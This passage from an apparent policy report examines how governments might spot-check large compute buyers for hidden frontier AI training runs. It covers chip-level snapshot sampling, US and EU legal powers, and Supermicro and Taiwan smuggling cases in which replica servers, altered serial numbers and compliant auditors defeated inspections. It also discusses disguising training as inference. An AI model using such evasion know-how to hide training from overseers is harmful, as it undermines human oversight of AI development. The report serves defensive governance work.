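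Northmere could also offer its own proof. Recent chips have secure areas that can certify what code ran without revealing anything else, so a customer could show, for example, that it ran a particular safety test and got a particular result. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had fully validated such methods in commercial use. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes some of them as already usable, but probably not secure against every government that might try to break them.

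### Inspecting a sample of chips

If chips kept a record of what they had trained, an inspection could reveal past work. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes such a system. Each chip's firmware, its built-in control software, would occasionally save a snapshot of the model the chip was training. An inspector would later examine a random sample of chips and ask the developer to match each snapshot to a declared training run. A snapshot that matched no declared run would be evidence of a hidden run.

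Sampling works because a frontier run uses so many chips. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and secretly trains a model on 32,500 of them for 90 days. Each chip saves a snapshot at random times, on average once every 90 days. About 20,500 of the chips in the run, or 63%, would then hold at least one snapshot of the hidden model. An inspector who sampled only ten of the company's 100,000 chips would have a 90% chance of finding a snapshot.

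Shavit proves that the company gains nothing by using each chip so briefly that most never save a snapshot. If the company spread the same work over 65,000 chips for 45 days, only 39% of them would hold a snapshot, but that is 25,600 chips, and the inspector's chance of finding one would rise to 95%. The proof assumes that the run fits within one monitoring period, that the inspection comes after it ends, and that the inspector knows about all of the company's chips.

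The chips in today's data centres do not keep such records. Firmware would have to save the snapshots in a form that the owner could neither erase nor forge, and developers would have to keep records detailed enough to explain them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects sophisticated on-chip verification to take a few years to develop and to reach enough of the world's chips. Among the experts it consulted, optimists think a version that rival states could trust would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, while pessimists think such a version is impossible. In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari listed tamper-resistant readings, a signed channel to the inspector and protected monitoring software as things engineers still needed to build.

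Until then, a team could only use substitutes such as the provider's logs. These are good enough for checking a customer like Northmere if the provider is honest, but much weaker for checking a developer that owns its chips and writes its own logs.

### How a check ends

In the simplest case, Northmere shows officials a working chatbot with millions of users, the traffic matches, and the officials close the file. This clears the company only for the period they examined. The records fit the company's account but don't prove that no training took place.

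If the answers are incomplete, officials can ask more questions or have the provider watch the account more closely. Heim and colleagues suggest that spot checks may be adequate for less risky activities and that riskier ones might need continuous monitoring. A company that fails to explain itself in a spot check could then face continuous monitoring.

Suspension is technically easy, since providers already cut off customers who break their terms of service. But if officials are wrong, each day without the cluster would waste about $3.9 million of Northmere's rented time, at $5 per chip-hour. Milder measures include stopping one job or reducing the number of chips until the company answers. In export cases, BIS can issue a temporary denial order, which bars a company from transactions involving US-controlled goods for an initial period of up to 180 days.

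Northmere can be penalized only if it broke a rule, and an undeclared training run breaks one only if a law required Northmere to declare it. If Northmere turned out to have a Chinese parent company, the export rules could apply. Civil penalties under the US export-control statute can reach $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If a court accepted the $350 million contract as the transaction, the maximum penalty would be $700 million.

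Officials would refer the worst cases to the Justice Department. Prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that someone wilfully broke the law, which carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. A classifier's output would be weak evidence for such a case. Emails in which Northmere's managers discussed how to mislead the provider would be much better evidence, and prosecutors have stronger powers than BIS to obtain them.

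### The powers of US officials

Most of BIS's powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets officials inspect and obtain records from anyone subject to it, subpoena documents and witnesses, and check goods after they have shipped. If a company ignores a subpoena, the government has to ask a federal court to enforce it. BIS can also make inspections a condition of an export licence. This is the simplest route, because a data centre that wants the chips agrees to visits in advance.

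These powers exist to enforce export controls. BIS could use them to find out whether a company in China controls Northmere. If Northmere were American and were renting chips in Texas to train a dangerous model for its own use, BIS would have little basis for investigating. Heim and colleagues looked at two other statutes and found neither sufficient. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers dealings with foreign persons and requires the president to keep a national emergency in force. The Defense Production Act lets the government demand information for studies of US industry, but it doesn't create an ongoing reporting system or a clear way to check the reports. The researchers concluded that oversight of domestic buyers would probably need new legislation.

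Northmere's chips are in Malaysia, and under international law US agents cannot inspect a building in another country without that country's consent, whatever US law allows. BIS therefore makes its checks abroad with the host government's permission, often with local officials present. Under a policy announced in October 2022, BIS can put a company on a warning list if the company's government blocks a check for 60 days, and on the Entity List after another 60. The threat of being listed is effective against companies that want to import US goods, but less so against a cloud customer that never imports anything.

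Records are easier to get than access to the building. Because the provider is American, officials can demand its files in the United States even when the data centre is abroad. The CLOUD Act of 2018 confirmed that US providers must hand over data they control wherever they store it, though this can conflict with the privacy laws of the country where the data is stored.

### May BIS regulate remote access?

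The November 2026 rule on remote access gives BIS a reason to ask who is using a foreign data centre, but the rule's legal basis is in doubt. BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside its regulations because the seller ships no goods, software or technology to the user. WilmerHale explains that the rule now treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use of installed chips as a "transfer (in-country)", which the regulations cover.

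This argument has some force. The chips are US-controlled goods, BIS has always been able to restrict what foreign owners do with them, and nobody disputes that it may forbid their use in a missile programme. The counter-argument is that the rule in practice regulates a service that one foreign company sells to another. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the statute to cloud access, which suggests it thought it lacked the authority. WilmerHale also point out that the rule does not identify the prohibition that a licence would lift for data centres already serving Chinese companies.

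The bill had some support from both parties but had not become law by mid-November 2026. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. A company that BIS penalised under the rule could challenge the rule in court. If BIS lost, officials would be left with their older powers over exports of the chips themselves. They already use one of these to require a licence when a company based in China remotely uses more than half of a data centre's compute.

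### Constitutional limits on inspections

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as people from unreasonable searches. The closest precedent for compute providers is *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*, which the Supreme Court decided by five votes to four in 2015. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to police on demand, and a hotelier who refused could go to jail. The Court struck the rule down because hoteliers could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced punishment.

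A cloud company's customer list is much like a hotel's guest register. A law that let officials walk into a provider's office and demand its customer files on the spot would probably fail for the same reason as the hotel law in *Patel*, which gave hotels no chance to contest a demand before a judge. An administrative subpoena would avoid that problem because the provider can contest it. The Court allows surprise inspections in a few "closely regulated" industries, and in *Patel* it named liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and scrapyards. Export rules cover advanced chips in detail, but cloud computing has no comparable history of regulation, so a court would probably treat cloud providers like hotels.

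Random selection fits these rules well. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner objects, but can get one without evidence of a violation by showing that they chose the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria. A random draw from all buyers above a threshold should meet that test more easily than a risk score that uses a director's nationality.

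The Stored Communications Act of 1986 may restrict spot checks more than the Constitution does. It limits what companies that sell computer processing to the public may tell the government about their customers. Officials can subpoena a customer's name, address, length of service, connection times and means of payment. More detailed records, such as logs of chip activity, generally require a court order, and to get one officials must show specific facts linking the records to a criminal investigation. They would have no such facts about a customer picked at random. Unless Congress wrote an exception, a spot check on a cloud customer might have to rely on the records available by subpoena and whatever the customer chose to provide.

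### Encrypted data and the case for billing records

Customers can encrypt their data so that even the provider cannot read it. In *Compute Monitoring* (Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, 2025), Lu argues that forcing providers to decrypt this data could violate the Constitution in two ways. It may be an unreasonable search, because a customer that encrypts its data has deliberately kept it private. Making a provider write software to break its own encryption could also be compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. Some US courts have treated encryption code as a form of speech.

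Neither point is settled. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption creates no right to privacy because it resembles writing in code or in a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment has not traditionally protected. Lu replies that encryption with a key nobody can guess works more like a lock, and that the Supreme Court has since become more protective of digital data. Courts almost had to resolve the speech argument in 2016, when the FBI demanded that Apple write software to unlock a gunman's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone by other means first.

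Lu largely agrees that a check can do without the encrypted data. Since 1979 the Supreme Court has held that people have no constitutional right to privacy in the phone numbers they dial, because they give those numbers to the phone company. By the same reasoning, she expects chip-hours, usage logs and payment details to fall outside the Fourth Amendment. Requiring providers to report this information should also survive a free-speech challenge, since it consists of plain facts that providers already collect. She thinks a duty to judge whether a customer's model could be used maliciously would be much more vulnerable to such a challenge, because such a judgment is an opinion.

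A workload classifier is more intrusive than a billing record but less intrusive than a search. It reads no content, but it infers something about private work that the customer may never have meant to disclose. Lu describes a split between federal appeals courts over whether police need a warrant to look at files that a company's software has flagged but no employee has opened. If courts treated compute the same way, officials in some states would need a warrant to follow up an automatic flag by examining the customer's data.

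Limiting checks to billing data is legally safer but makes them less useful, as Lu acknowledges. In Northmere's case, the bill would show that the company might have used 10^26 FLOP, but not whether the chatbot story is true. Officials would then have to rely on the interview or find enough evidence in the money trail to persuade a judge.

### The European Commission's powers over model developers

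The EU's AI Act regulates the companies that develop AI models, which it calls "providers", rather than the sale of compute. Under Article 91, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to assess whether it complies. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request and set a deadline.

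If the documents are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a serious risk across the EU, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself. It can demand access to the model through the developer's software interface or to the source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

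The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. If Northmere trained such a model and offered it in the EU, the Commission could ask how much compute it had used and fine it for a misleading answer. Officials could not search a data centre or demand the cloud company's invoices under either article, so the Commission would have to judge the answer mainly from Northmere's own documents and from the model. If Northmere kept the model out of the EU, the Commission would have no power to ask for this information.

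## What checks in chip-export cases have found and missed

Enforcement of US chip-export rules is the closest thing to a field test of spot checks. In several recent cases, company auditors or US officials went to see whether advanced chips were where the buyer had said they would be. Most of these cases are unfinished. An indictment contains only allegations, and a guilty plea establishes only what that defendant did.

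### Spot checks by Nvidia's distributors

In late 2024, the US Commerce Department asked Nvidia to find out how its chips were reaching China, according to TweakTown's summary of reports by The Information and Reuters. Nvidia asked Dell and Supermicro, which build and sell servers containing its chips, to spot-check their customers in Southeast Asia. These checks resemble what Egan and Heim had in mind, except that the inspectors worked for the sellers rather than a government.

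Five people involved in smuggling told The Information that they had got past recent Supermicro inspections. Some customers had copied serial numbers from the servers they bought onto other machines. In other cases, smugglers had changed the serial number that a server's software reports. An inspector who compared serial numbers with a sales list would have found a match either way.

These accounts show that evasion was possible, but not how often it worked. Smugglers would have had less reason to talk about inspections they failed, so the accounts may leave those out. TweakTown also gives no total for the inspections, so the five smugglers could be most of those Supermicro visited or only a few.

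### Replica servers in the Supermicro case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to Supermicro with conspiring to divert its servers to China. They were Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, general manager of the Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that an unnamed company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming to be the end user, then had many of them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

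Supermicro's own compliance staff noticed the buyer's growing purchases, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The first stage of screening seems to have worked. But prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang got the holds lifted, and that Chang arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to show that the buyer had enough data-centre space.

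In August 2025, the compliance team counted 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). The indictment alleges that the auditors were looking at non-working replicas and that the real servers were already in China. One auditor was not on site. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* quotes prosecutors as saying that he was enjoying entertainment the buyer had paid for.

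In December 2025, a US Commerce Department officer carried out the next check, a post-shipment verification, which is an end-use check made after delivery. Prosecutors allege that Sun and another broker had prepared some of the same replicas by switching labels and serial numbers. Sun then answered the officer's questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm, according to EconoTimes' account of the indictment.

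The counts failed because they established only that a room contained a certain number of boxes with the right labels, and the buyer had supplied the room, the boxes and the labels. Running a calculation on a few randomly chosen machines would have been a much better test, since a replica cannot compute anything.

The auditors could also have asked why such valuable machines were sitting in a warehouse. If each server held eight chips, a common number, 2,107 servers would contain about 16,900. At Heim and Egan's 2023 price of $5 per chip-hour, renting them out could have brought in about $2 million a day. Even at half that price, a genuine cloud company would have had a strong reason to start using them quickly.

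Prosecutors had evidence that the inspectors lacked, all of it from sources other than the servers. Surveillance cameras had filmed the work on the replicas, and the defendants had discussed orders, destinations and concealment on encrypted messaging apps. The buyer's payments had passed through banks in New York.

It is less clear how investigators first learned of the scheme, or whether the December check fooled them. BIS worked on the case with the FBI, and prosecutors filed the indictment only three months after the check, so investigators may already have suspected the buyer when the officer arrived. If so, the visit could have been useful even though the officer saw no real servers, because any lies told to the officer would have been further evidence for prosecutors.

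Advance notice helped the alleged smugglers. EconoTimes dates the recording of the label-switching to 18 December, the day before the inspection. An officer who arrived unannounced a day earlier might have found replicas with the wrong serial numbers. The replicas had been available since August, so a surprise visit might not have exposed them, but it would have left less time to prepare them.

Supermicro, which is not a defendant, said that the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it was cooperating with the investigation (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*). An Nvidia spokesperson called the enforcement mechanisms "rigorous and effective" and said that Nvidia does not service or support diverted systems. The lack of support may make smuggled servers less valuable, but it evidently did not deter buyers who were paying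 hundreds of millions of dollars for them.

### A failed inspection in Taiwan

In August 2026, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung charged nine people over the export of servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. One of the nine worked for Nvidia and two for Supermicro. The companies' formal rules were strict, according to *串谋走私AI服务器至大陆 台起诉英伟达美超微员工等九人* in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. A buyer had to be on an Nvidia-approved list and declare the end user and the purpose. An order for eight or more servers also required an on-site inspection.

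A Taiwanese server trader called Flying Tiger Tech ordered 130 servers, saying it would install them in Taiwan. Inspectors visited the data centre in September 2025. They found a working site without the racks, power or bandwidth for 130 servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, which relays a report by the Taiwanese outlet Digitimes. The trader had shown them only a price quotation for the space, not a lease. The sale went ahead after an Nvidia sales manager told headquarters that the inspection was complete.

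The site plainly could not do what the buyer said it would do, so the inspectors did not need to uncover anything hidden. But no one had both the authority and the motive to stop the sale. Prosecutors allege that one Supermicro manager coached the trader through the review, and that another found out where the servers were going and took a share of the money. A distributor paid for the servers in advance, which kept the source of the trader's money out of the review.

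The sums involved help explain why the rules failed. According to Lianhe Zaobao, prosecutors put the profit on the 74 servers that reached China at $21.2 million, or about $287,000 per server. They say the two Supermicro employees received bonuses of about $63,000 and $84,000. Inspections are a weak safeguard when the people running them earn money if the sale goes through, even if most of them are honest.

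Supermicro delivered the servers in three batches, of 2, 64 and 64, in January and March 2026. All 66 servers in the first two batches went to China, 50 of them through Indonesia. A second visit to the data centre before the last delivery would have shown that these servers were not there. Eight servers from the last batch also got out, through Japan and Hong Kong. Taiwanese customs stopped the other 56 on their way to Japan.

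Customs stopped the shipment by demanding an export permit, a simpler method than the sellers' inspection, which had failed. The defendants then tried to get the permit with faked pages from Supermicro's website. Customs officers also had no bonus that depended on the sale. Still, they stopped only 43% of the order, and the servers that went directly to China had also left from Taiwan.

### A shell company in Texas

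Alan Hao Hsu, a businessman from the Houston area, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) quotes the US attorney describing Hao Global as a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources". The company had received more than $50 million in wire transfers from companies and people with ties to China.

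Hao Global would have passed a simple registry check. It had existed since 2014 but did nothing until October 2024, when it began buying H100 and H200 chips from a supplier in North Carolina, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. It operated from a vacant office suite with a fake address, and by May 2025 it had bought or tried to buy chips worth $160.8 million. Hsu had acknowledged in writing that the chips could not leave the country without a licence.

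This is the clearest example of the kind of buyer that worried Egan and Heim. Visiting the office would have raised doubts within minutes, and asking where the money came from might have ended the sale. Neither check requires technical knowledge of chips, and an investigator could do both just as easily with a company that rents compute as with one that buys hardware.

Commerce agents stopped a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta in February 2025. In a related case three months later, an undercover agent watched workers in a New Jersey warehouse replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, and agents seized equipment worth more than $30 million the next day. These physical checks worked because the agents arrived without warning and saw the goods before they left the country. Even so, prosecutors estimate that chips worth about $50 million reached China through Hsu's scheme.

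### Where the cases stand

The table gives the position at the start of December 2026.

| Case | Who | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | Sun | Pleaded guilty to four counts; sentencing due on 8 September 2027 |
| Supermicro | Liaw | Pleaded not guilty; due in court on 3 May 2027 |
| Supermicro | Chang | Fugitive |
| Hao Global | Hsu and his company | Pleaded guilty |
| Taiwan | Nine people | Charged in August 2026; two have confessed |
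| Megaspeed | Nobody | No charges announced |

Sun's guilty plea is the strongest support so far for the replica story, since he is one of the two men the cameras allegedly filmed. He admitted conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask. A jury could still decide that Liaw was not involved. Liaw's trial was due to start on 2 November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, but the court date in a later EconoTimes report suggests a six-month delay.

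Sending these servers to China breaks US export rules but is not a crime in Taiwan, according to CNA's *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case*, so prosecutors in the Taiwanese case relied mainly on charges of breach of trust and forgery. If the defendants had not deceived anyone, Taiwan might have been unable to prosecute them. A foreign partner can therefore help with a US check only as far as its own law allows.

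### Megaspeed

A company can still face allegations about what it did with its chips after a visit, as Megaspeed did. The Singapore cloud company, which came under investigation in 2024, grew out of an offshore unit that 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud firm with state investors, set up in 2023. It spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia chips, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. The newspaper reported allegations that Megaspeed had sent chips on to China or made them available to Chinese companies. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

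A visit can test only the first allegation, smuggling. If BIS agents had found every chip in its declared place in June 2025, they could have ruled out smuggling but would still not have known who was using the chips. US rules at that time generally let Chinese companies rent chips abroad. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), which goes through the government's joint statement in detail, mentions no finding from the visit.

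Nvidia's position was also hard for outsiders to determine. According to the joint statement, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. Yet in October it publicly denied that the company had ties to China and said its own visits to Megaspeed's sites had found no diversion. Both accounts can be true, because a supplier may stop selling as a precaution. But anyone relying on Nvidia's public account would have thought the matter closed, even though Nvidia had already stopped selling to the company and the government was still investigating.

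The sales ban may not have worked either. Chris McGuire, a technology expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, says Megaspeed kept buying chips afterwards, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), an article on a conservative news site. He also asked whether the ban covered two Megaspeed subsidiaries. One supplier's ban does not stop resellers or other suppliers from dealing with the company. Adding Megaspeed to the Entity List would have legally restricted all of them, but the Commerce Department never did so.

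This is the main complaint of the department's critics. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted Megaspeed blacklisted for months and that the decision lay with Commerce. MeriTalk reports that Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the commerce secretary on 15 November 2026 that his department had delayed restrictions despite repeated national security warnings. The joint statement did not explain the decision. One possible defence is that a public listing warns suspects, who may then destroy records, but Megaspeed already knew about the investigation by June 2025.

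Seventeen months passed between the visit and the joint statement. In that time, a company with 32,500 H100s could have completed five consecutive training runs of 10^26 FLOP. Delay is harmful in smuggling cases, but officials can still stop the next shipment of chips. If the problem is an undeclared model, the developer may have copied or released it long before the investigation ends.

Poor cooperation between governments may have caused part of the delay. Singapore held the passport of Megaspeed's former chief executive for eight months while it sought American help tracing server shipments, according to RedState, and two people familiar with the case described Washington's cooperation as limited. Singapore's officers need US sales records to interpret what they find on a visit.

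### How much BIS can check

BIS checks some buyers before it approves an export and some shipments after they arrive. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026) reported in June that officers conduct post-shipment verifications on less than 1% of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year.

That low share matters less for a large scheme, which has more shipments to check. If officials checked 1% of shipments at random, a buyer with 50 shipments would have a 39% chance of at least one check, and a buyer with 100 would have a 63% chance. The share covers all kinds of items, not just chips, and only exports that openly go to China or Hong Kong. Smuggled chips usually travel with papers for Malaysia, Singapore or another country, so the share is weak evidence of how often officials check them.

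BIS chooses which shipments to check rather than sampling at random, and its choices may be poor. A separate audit in May of controls on Russia and Belarus, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), found weaknesses in how BIS selected high-risk shipments for checks, recorded and rated the results, and followed up on possible violations. BIS agreed with four of the six recommendations. Poor follow-up is especially damaging because a buyer that fails a check without consequences has little reason to fear the next one.

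BIS has a small staff for an agency that polices exports of all kinds. In June 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Export Controls* (2025), a review of BIS's resources from 2013 to 2024. The enforcement side had grown by 76 positions to 247, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025). BIS asked for $132 million more for the 2026 fiscal year to hire almost 200 special agents and 18 export control officers, who monitor compliance abroad. Congress raised BIS's budget by 23%, according to The Next Web. The request for 2027 would add 40 officers stationed abroad, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request FY2027*.

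These requests respond to a long-standing complaint. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that BIS could not afford enough checks abroad, including in countries where companies were known to pass semiconductors on to Russia. BIS also borrows inspectors. In a review of firearms exports, GAO found that staff who promote American exports sometimes carry out end-use checks as well, so the same official might help a foreign distributor win business and later have to decide whether it can be trusted. Taiwan's prosecutors describe a similar conflict of interest among sales staff, who personally had far more money at stake.

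A team checking large compute buyers would have only a few dozen to examine, whereas BIS struggles because a few hundred people oversee an enormous number of shipments. The shortage of officers abroad would still matter, since many of the data centres are in Southeast Asia. The quality of each visit would also matter, because checking every buyer once a year achieves little if a buyer can pass with a warehouse full of replicas.

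### Why court cases cannot give a detection rate

Nobody knows how many chips are diverted, so the share that these checks catch can't be calculated. A Financial Times investigation estimated that China obtained about $1 billion worth of advanced AI processors in the three months after a major tightening of US controls, as The Next Web reports. The alleged Supermicro scheme diverted at least $510 million worth in about three weeks. If the two periods overlap, as seems likely, this scheme alone would account for about half of the newspaper's total, which would mean that either it dominated the trade for a while or the estimate is too low.

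The value of a scheme's purchases is also a poor measure of how much reached China. Prosecutors say the Southeast Asian company's purchases totaled $2.5 billion, but they do not claim in the press release that every server went to China. Megaspeed spent $2 billion on chips, and no court has found that any of them were diverted. Adding the two figures would therefore give a poor estimate of how much hardware reached China.

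Prosecutions also don't show what share of smuggling schemes the authorities catch. According to the joint statement, US authorities have charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. Those six would account for every scheme if there were no others, but only 10% if there were 60.

Court records may also make checks look worse than they are, because a refused sale rarely leads to an indictment or a news story. Suppose that 100 buyers try to divert chips. If checks stop 80 of them before the sale and prosecutors later catch five of the other 20, the public sees five prosecutions, each involving a check that failed. The public would see the same five prosecutions if checks had stopped only five buyers and prosecutors had caught five of the other 95.

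The schemes that reach court are also unusual in that they tend to be large and to involve people whom prosecutors can arrest and who left behind messages, bank transfers or video. A small, careful smuggler in a country that does not cooperate is much less likely to appear in the record. For all these reasons, the cases cannot provide a measured detection rate to replace the 60% assumed in the earlier calculations.

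Officials could measure how often checks fail by picking buyers at random and investigating each one thoroughly, much as the Danish tax authority did with taxpayers. A cheaper method would be to plant a few replica servers among real ones at a cooperating data centre and see how many ordinary inspectors notice them. This would test only one kind of deception, but it would count inspectors' failures as well as their successes.

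### From missing chips to hidden training

All the checks described here looked for hardware that might have gone to China, and the replicas fooled people who were trying to find out where the servers were. With a cloud customer such as Northmere, inspectors who found the chips in the right place would learn almost nothing about what the customer had computed on them. No inspector in these cases had to work out what a chip had been computing, so the failures are not evidence that such a check would fail.

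Some of the methods that worked would carry over to checks on cloud customers. Hao Global's bank transfers would have looked just as suspicious if it had rented its chips. The Taiwanese inspectors compared a declared purpose with the capacity of a site, and officials could do the same with a cloud customer's order. Unannounced visits should also help, because a customer that has to invent an explanation on the spot is more likely to get it wrong.

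Disguising what chips are used for may take more resources than faking a server. The alleged smugglers needed only empty shells and labels to fake servers, whereas disguising training as inference slowed the training by at least 28% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests.

However, delay hinders checks on cloud use more than checks on hardware. If a server has gone to China, an inspector can still discover a year later that it is missing by insisting on seeing it work. An inspector who arrives a year after a training run in the cloud has to rely on logs that the provider may not have kept.

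## Working with compute providers and AI companies

A spot-check team would need arrangements with compute providers before it checked anyone, so that it doesn't depend on logs that may not exist. These arrangements would cover which records providers keep, what they report, and what information they receive in return. Egan and Heim focus on what providers would report to the government. Banks both report to the government and receive information from it, and their experience suggests what a two-way system for compute could achieve.

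### What each side can tell the other

A provider knows how large an order is, who claims to own the customer, which account pays the bills and which customers it has turned away. Officials know whom they are investigating and what their earlier checks found. Suppose officials discover that Northmere, the invented Singapore company, shares a director and bank account with three other new companies. If they give providers those details, each provider can search its customer files the same day. Otherwise, the other three companies can keep renting chips even after officials close the file on Northmere.

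For a compute provider, learning that another provider refused a customer can be as useful as learning the customer's name. Suppose a front company can approach five providers, and each has a 30% chance of detecting it. If the providers don't tell each other about refusals, the company needs only one to accept it, so its chance of success is 1 − 0.3^5, or 99.8%. If every provider hears about the first refusal and honours it, the company must get past the first provider it approaches, and its chance falls to 70%. If each provider had a 90% chance of detecting the company, sharing refusals would cut its chance of success from 41% to 10%.

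By the same arithmetic, sharing refusals could hurt honest companies. If five providers each wrongly refuse 10% of them and decide independently, only one in 100,000 would be refused by all five. If the other providers copied the first one's refusals, one in ten would lose access to the whole market. A shared refusal should therefore lead to an official inquiry rather than an automatic ban, and a team watching a few dozen buyers could handle these inquiries.

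US export rules already pass some of this information through private companies. Under the rule of November 2026, an exporter that ships chips to a foreign data centre without a licence must warn the data centre that a later change to a restricted use needs authorisation, according to the National Law Review. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would make chip makers share credible information about possible diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders had agreed by early December 2026 to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. The Chip Security Act concerns where chips go, so it would not make a cloud company report a suspicious customer using chips that never move.

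### How banks share information

Section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets investigators ask US banks whether they have dealt with a suspect. The investigating agency sends the name to the Treasury's FinCEN, which puts it on a secure website. Banks must then search for accounts the suspect held in the past 12 months and for other transactions from the past six. They have two weeks to report a match and do not reply if they find nothing, according to FinCEN. A match is only a lead, and investigators still need a subpoena or similar order to obtain the records.

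FinCEN had processed 9,091 such requests by 23 June 2026, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Terrorism and money laundering aggregates published* (2026). A year earlier the total was 7,948, of which 89% concerned money laundering and the rest terrorism (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). Investigators made about 22 requests a week between the two counts. The system is quick, but it searches for names, so it misses a suspect who has moved to a new shell company. When a bank doesn't respond, FinCEN also cannot tell whether the bank searched carefully or not at all.

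Far more reports go in the other direction. Banks and other financial firms filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports in the 2024 fiscal year, according to ABA Banking Journal. FinCEN (2025) found that ten firms filed about 45% of them, an average of nearly 580 reports a day each. The reports do help, and depending on the type of crime, 16% to 40% of FBI investigations were linked to reports of suspicious activity or large cash transactions. But no agency can discuss millions of reports with the firms that filed them. FinCEN mostly replies with advisories and trend analyses (FinCEN, 2026), so a bank learns what money launderers are doing in general but seldom whether its own suspicion was right.

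Under section 314(b), banks can also warn each other. Sharing is voluntary, and the law protects participating banks from lawsuits over it. In June 2026, FinCEN guidance extended the scheme to suspected fraud, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud* (2026). The law firm Willkie (2026) notes that banks may share information in real time, including internet addresses and signs that several accounts have similar identifying details. Compute providers could use the same clues to recognise one buyer behind several companies. However, some banks have little reason to take part, because the bank that does the work of answering gets less of the benefit than its competitor.

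Britain's Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce (JMLIT), which began in 2015, brings together investigators and vetted staff from about 40 financial institutions to work on live cases. Investigators can explain why they suspect someone, and several banks can follow the same money at once. The taskforce also sends alerts about new laundering methods to the wider industry. The National Crime Agency, which runs JMLIT, says it has supported more than 950 investigations, which contributed to over 280 arrests and the seizure or freezing of more than £86 million.

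These are the agency's own figures, and nobody knows how many of the arrests would have happened anyway. The money is also a tiny share of the more than £100 billion that the agency has estimated criminals launder through Britain each year. Detailed discussion takes time, so JMLIT can handle only a small fraction of cases.

### Dozens of customers instead of millions

Much of that difficulty goes away because there are few large compute buyers. FinCEN's 2024 budget allowed for one employee per roughly 13,000 suspicious activity reports. A compute team of 20 people watching 30 buyers would have two people for every three buyers. Its staff could meet each large provider every quarter, discuss the provider's biggest customers by name and explain how each recent check ended.

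This makes JMLIT a better model than section 314(a) for frontier-scale buyers. If a provider reports that Northmere's funding is unclear, officials could reply that they have identified the investors and found nothing wrong, or that the provider missed a shared director. The provider could then correct its screening. Requests like those under section 314(a) would still be useful for searching smaller accounts, which are too numerous to discuss individually.

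However, secrets are harder to keep when so few companies are involved. FinCEN can publish a trend drawn from thousands of reports without identifying anyone. An alert about a new Singapore company with 32,500 chips in Malaysia would identify Northmere to much of the industry. If officials asked ten providers whether they serve Northmere, all ten would learn that officials are interested in it, and the nine that don't serve it would learn that a competitor probably has the contract. Officials could avoid this by approaching only the likely provider, or by asking every provider for a routine list of its large customers.

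### Antitrust law and private set intersection

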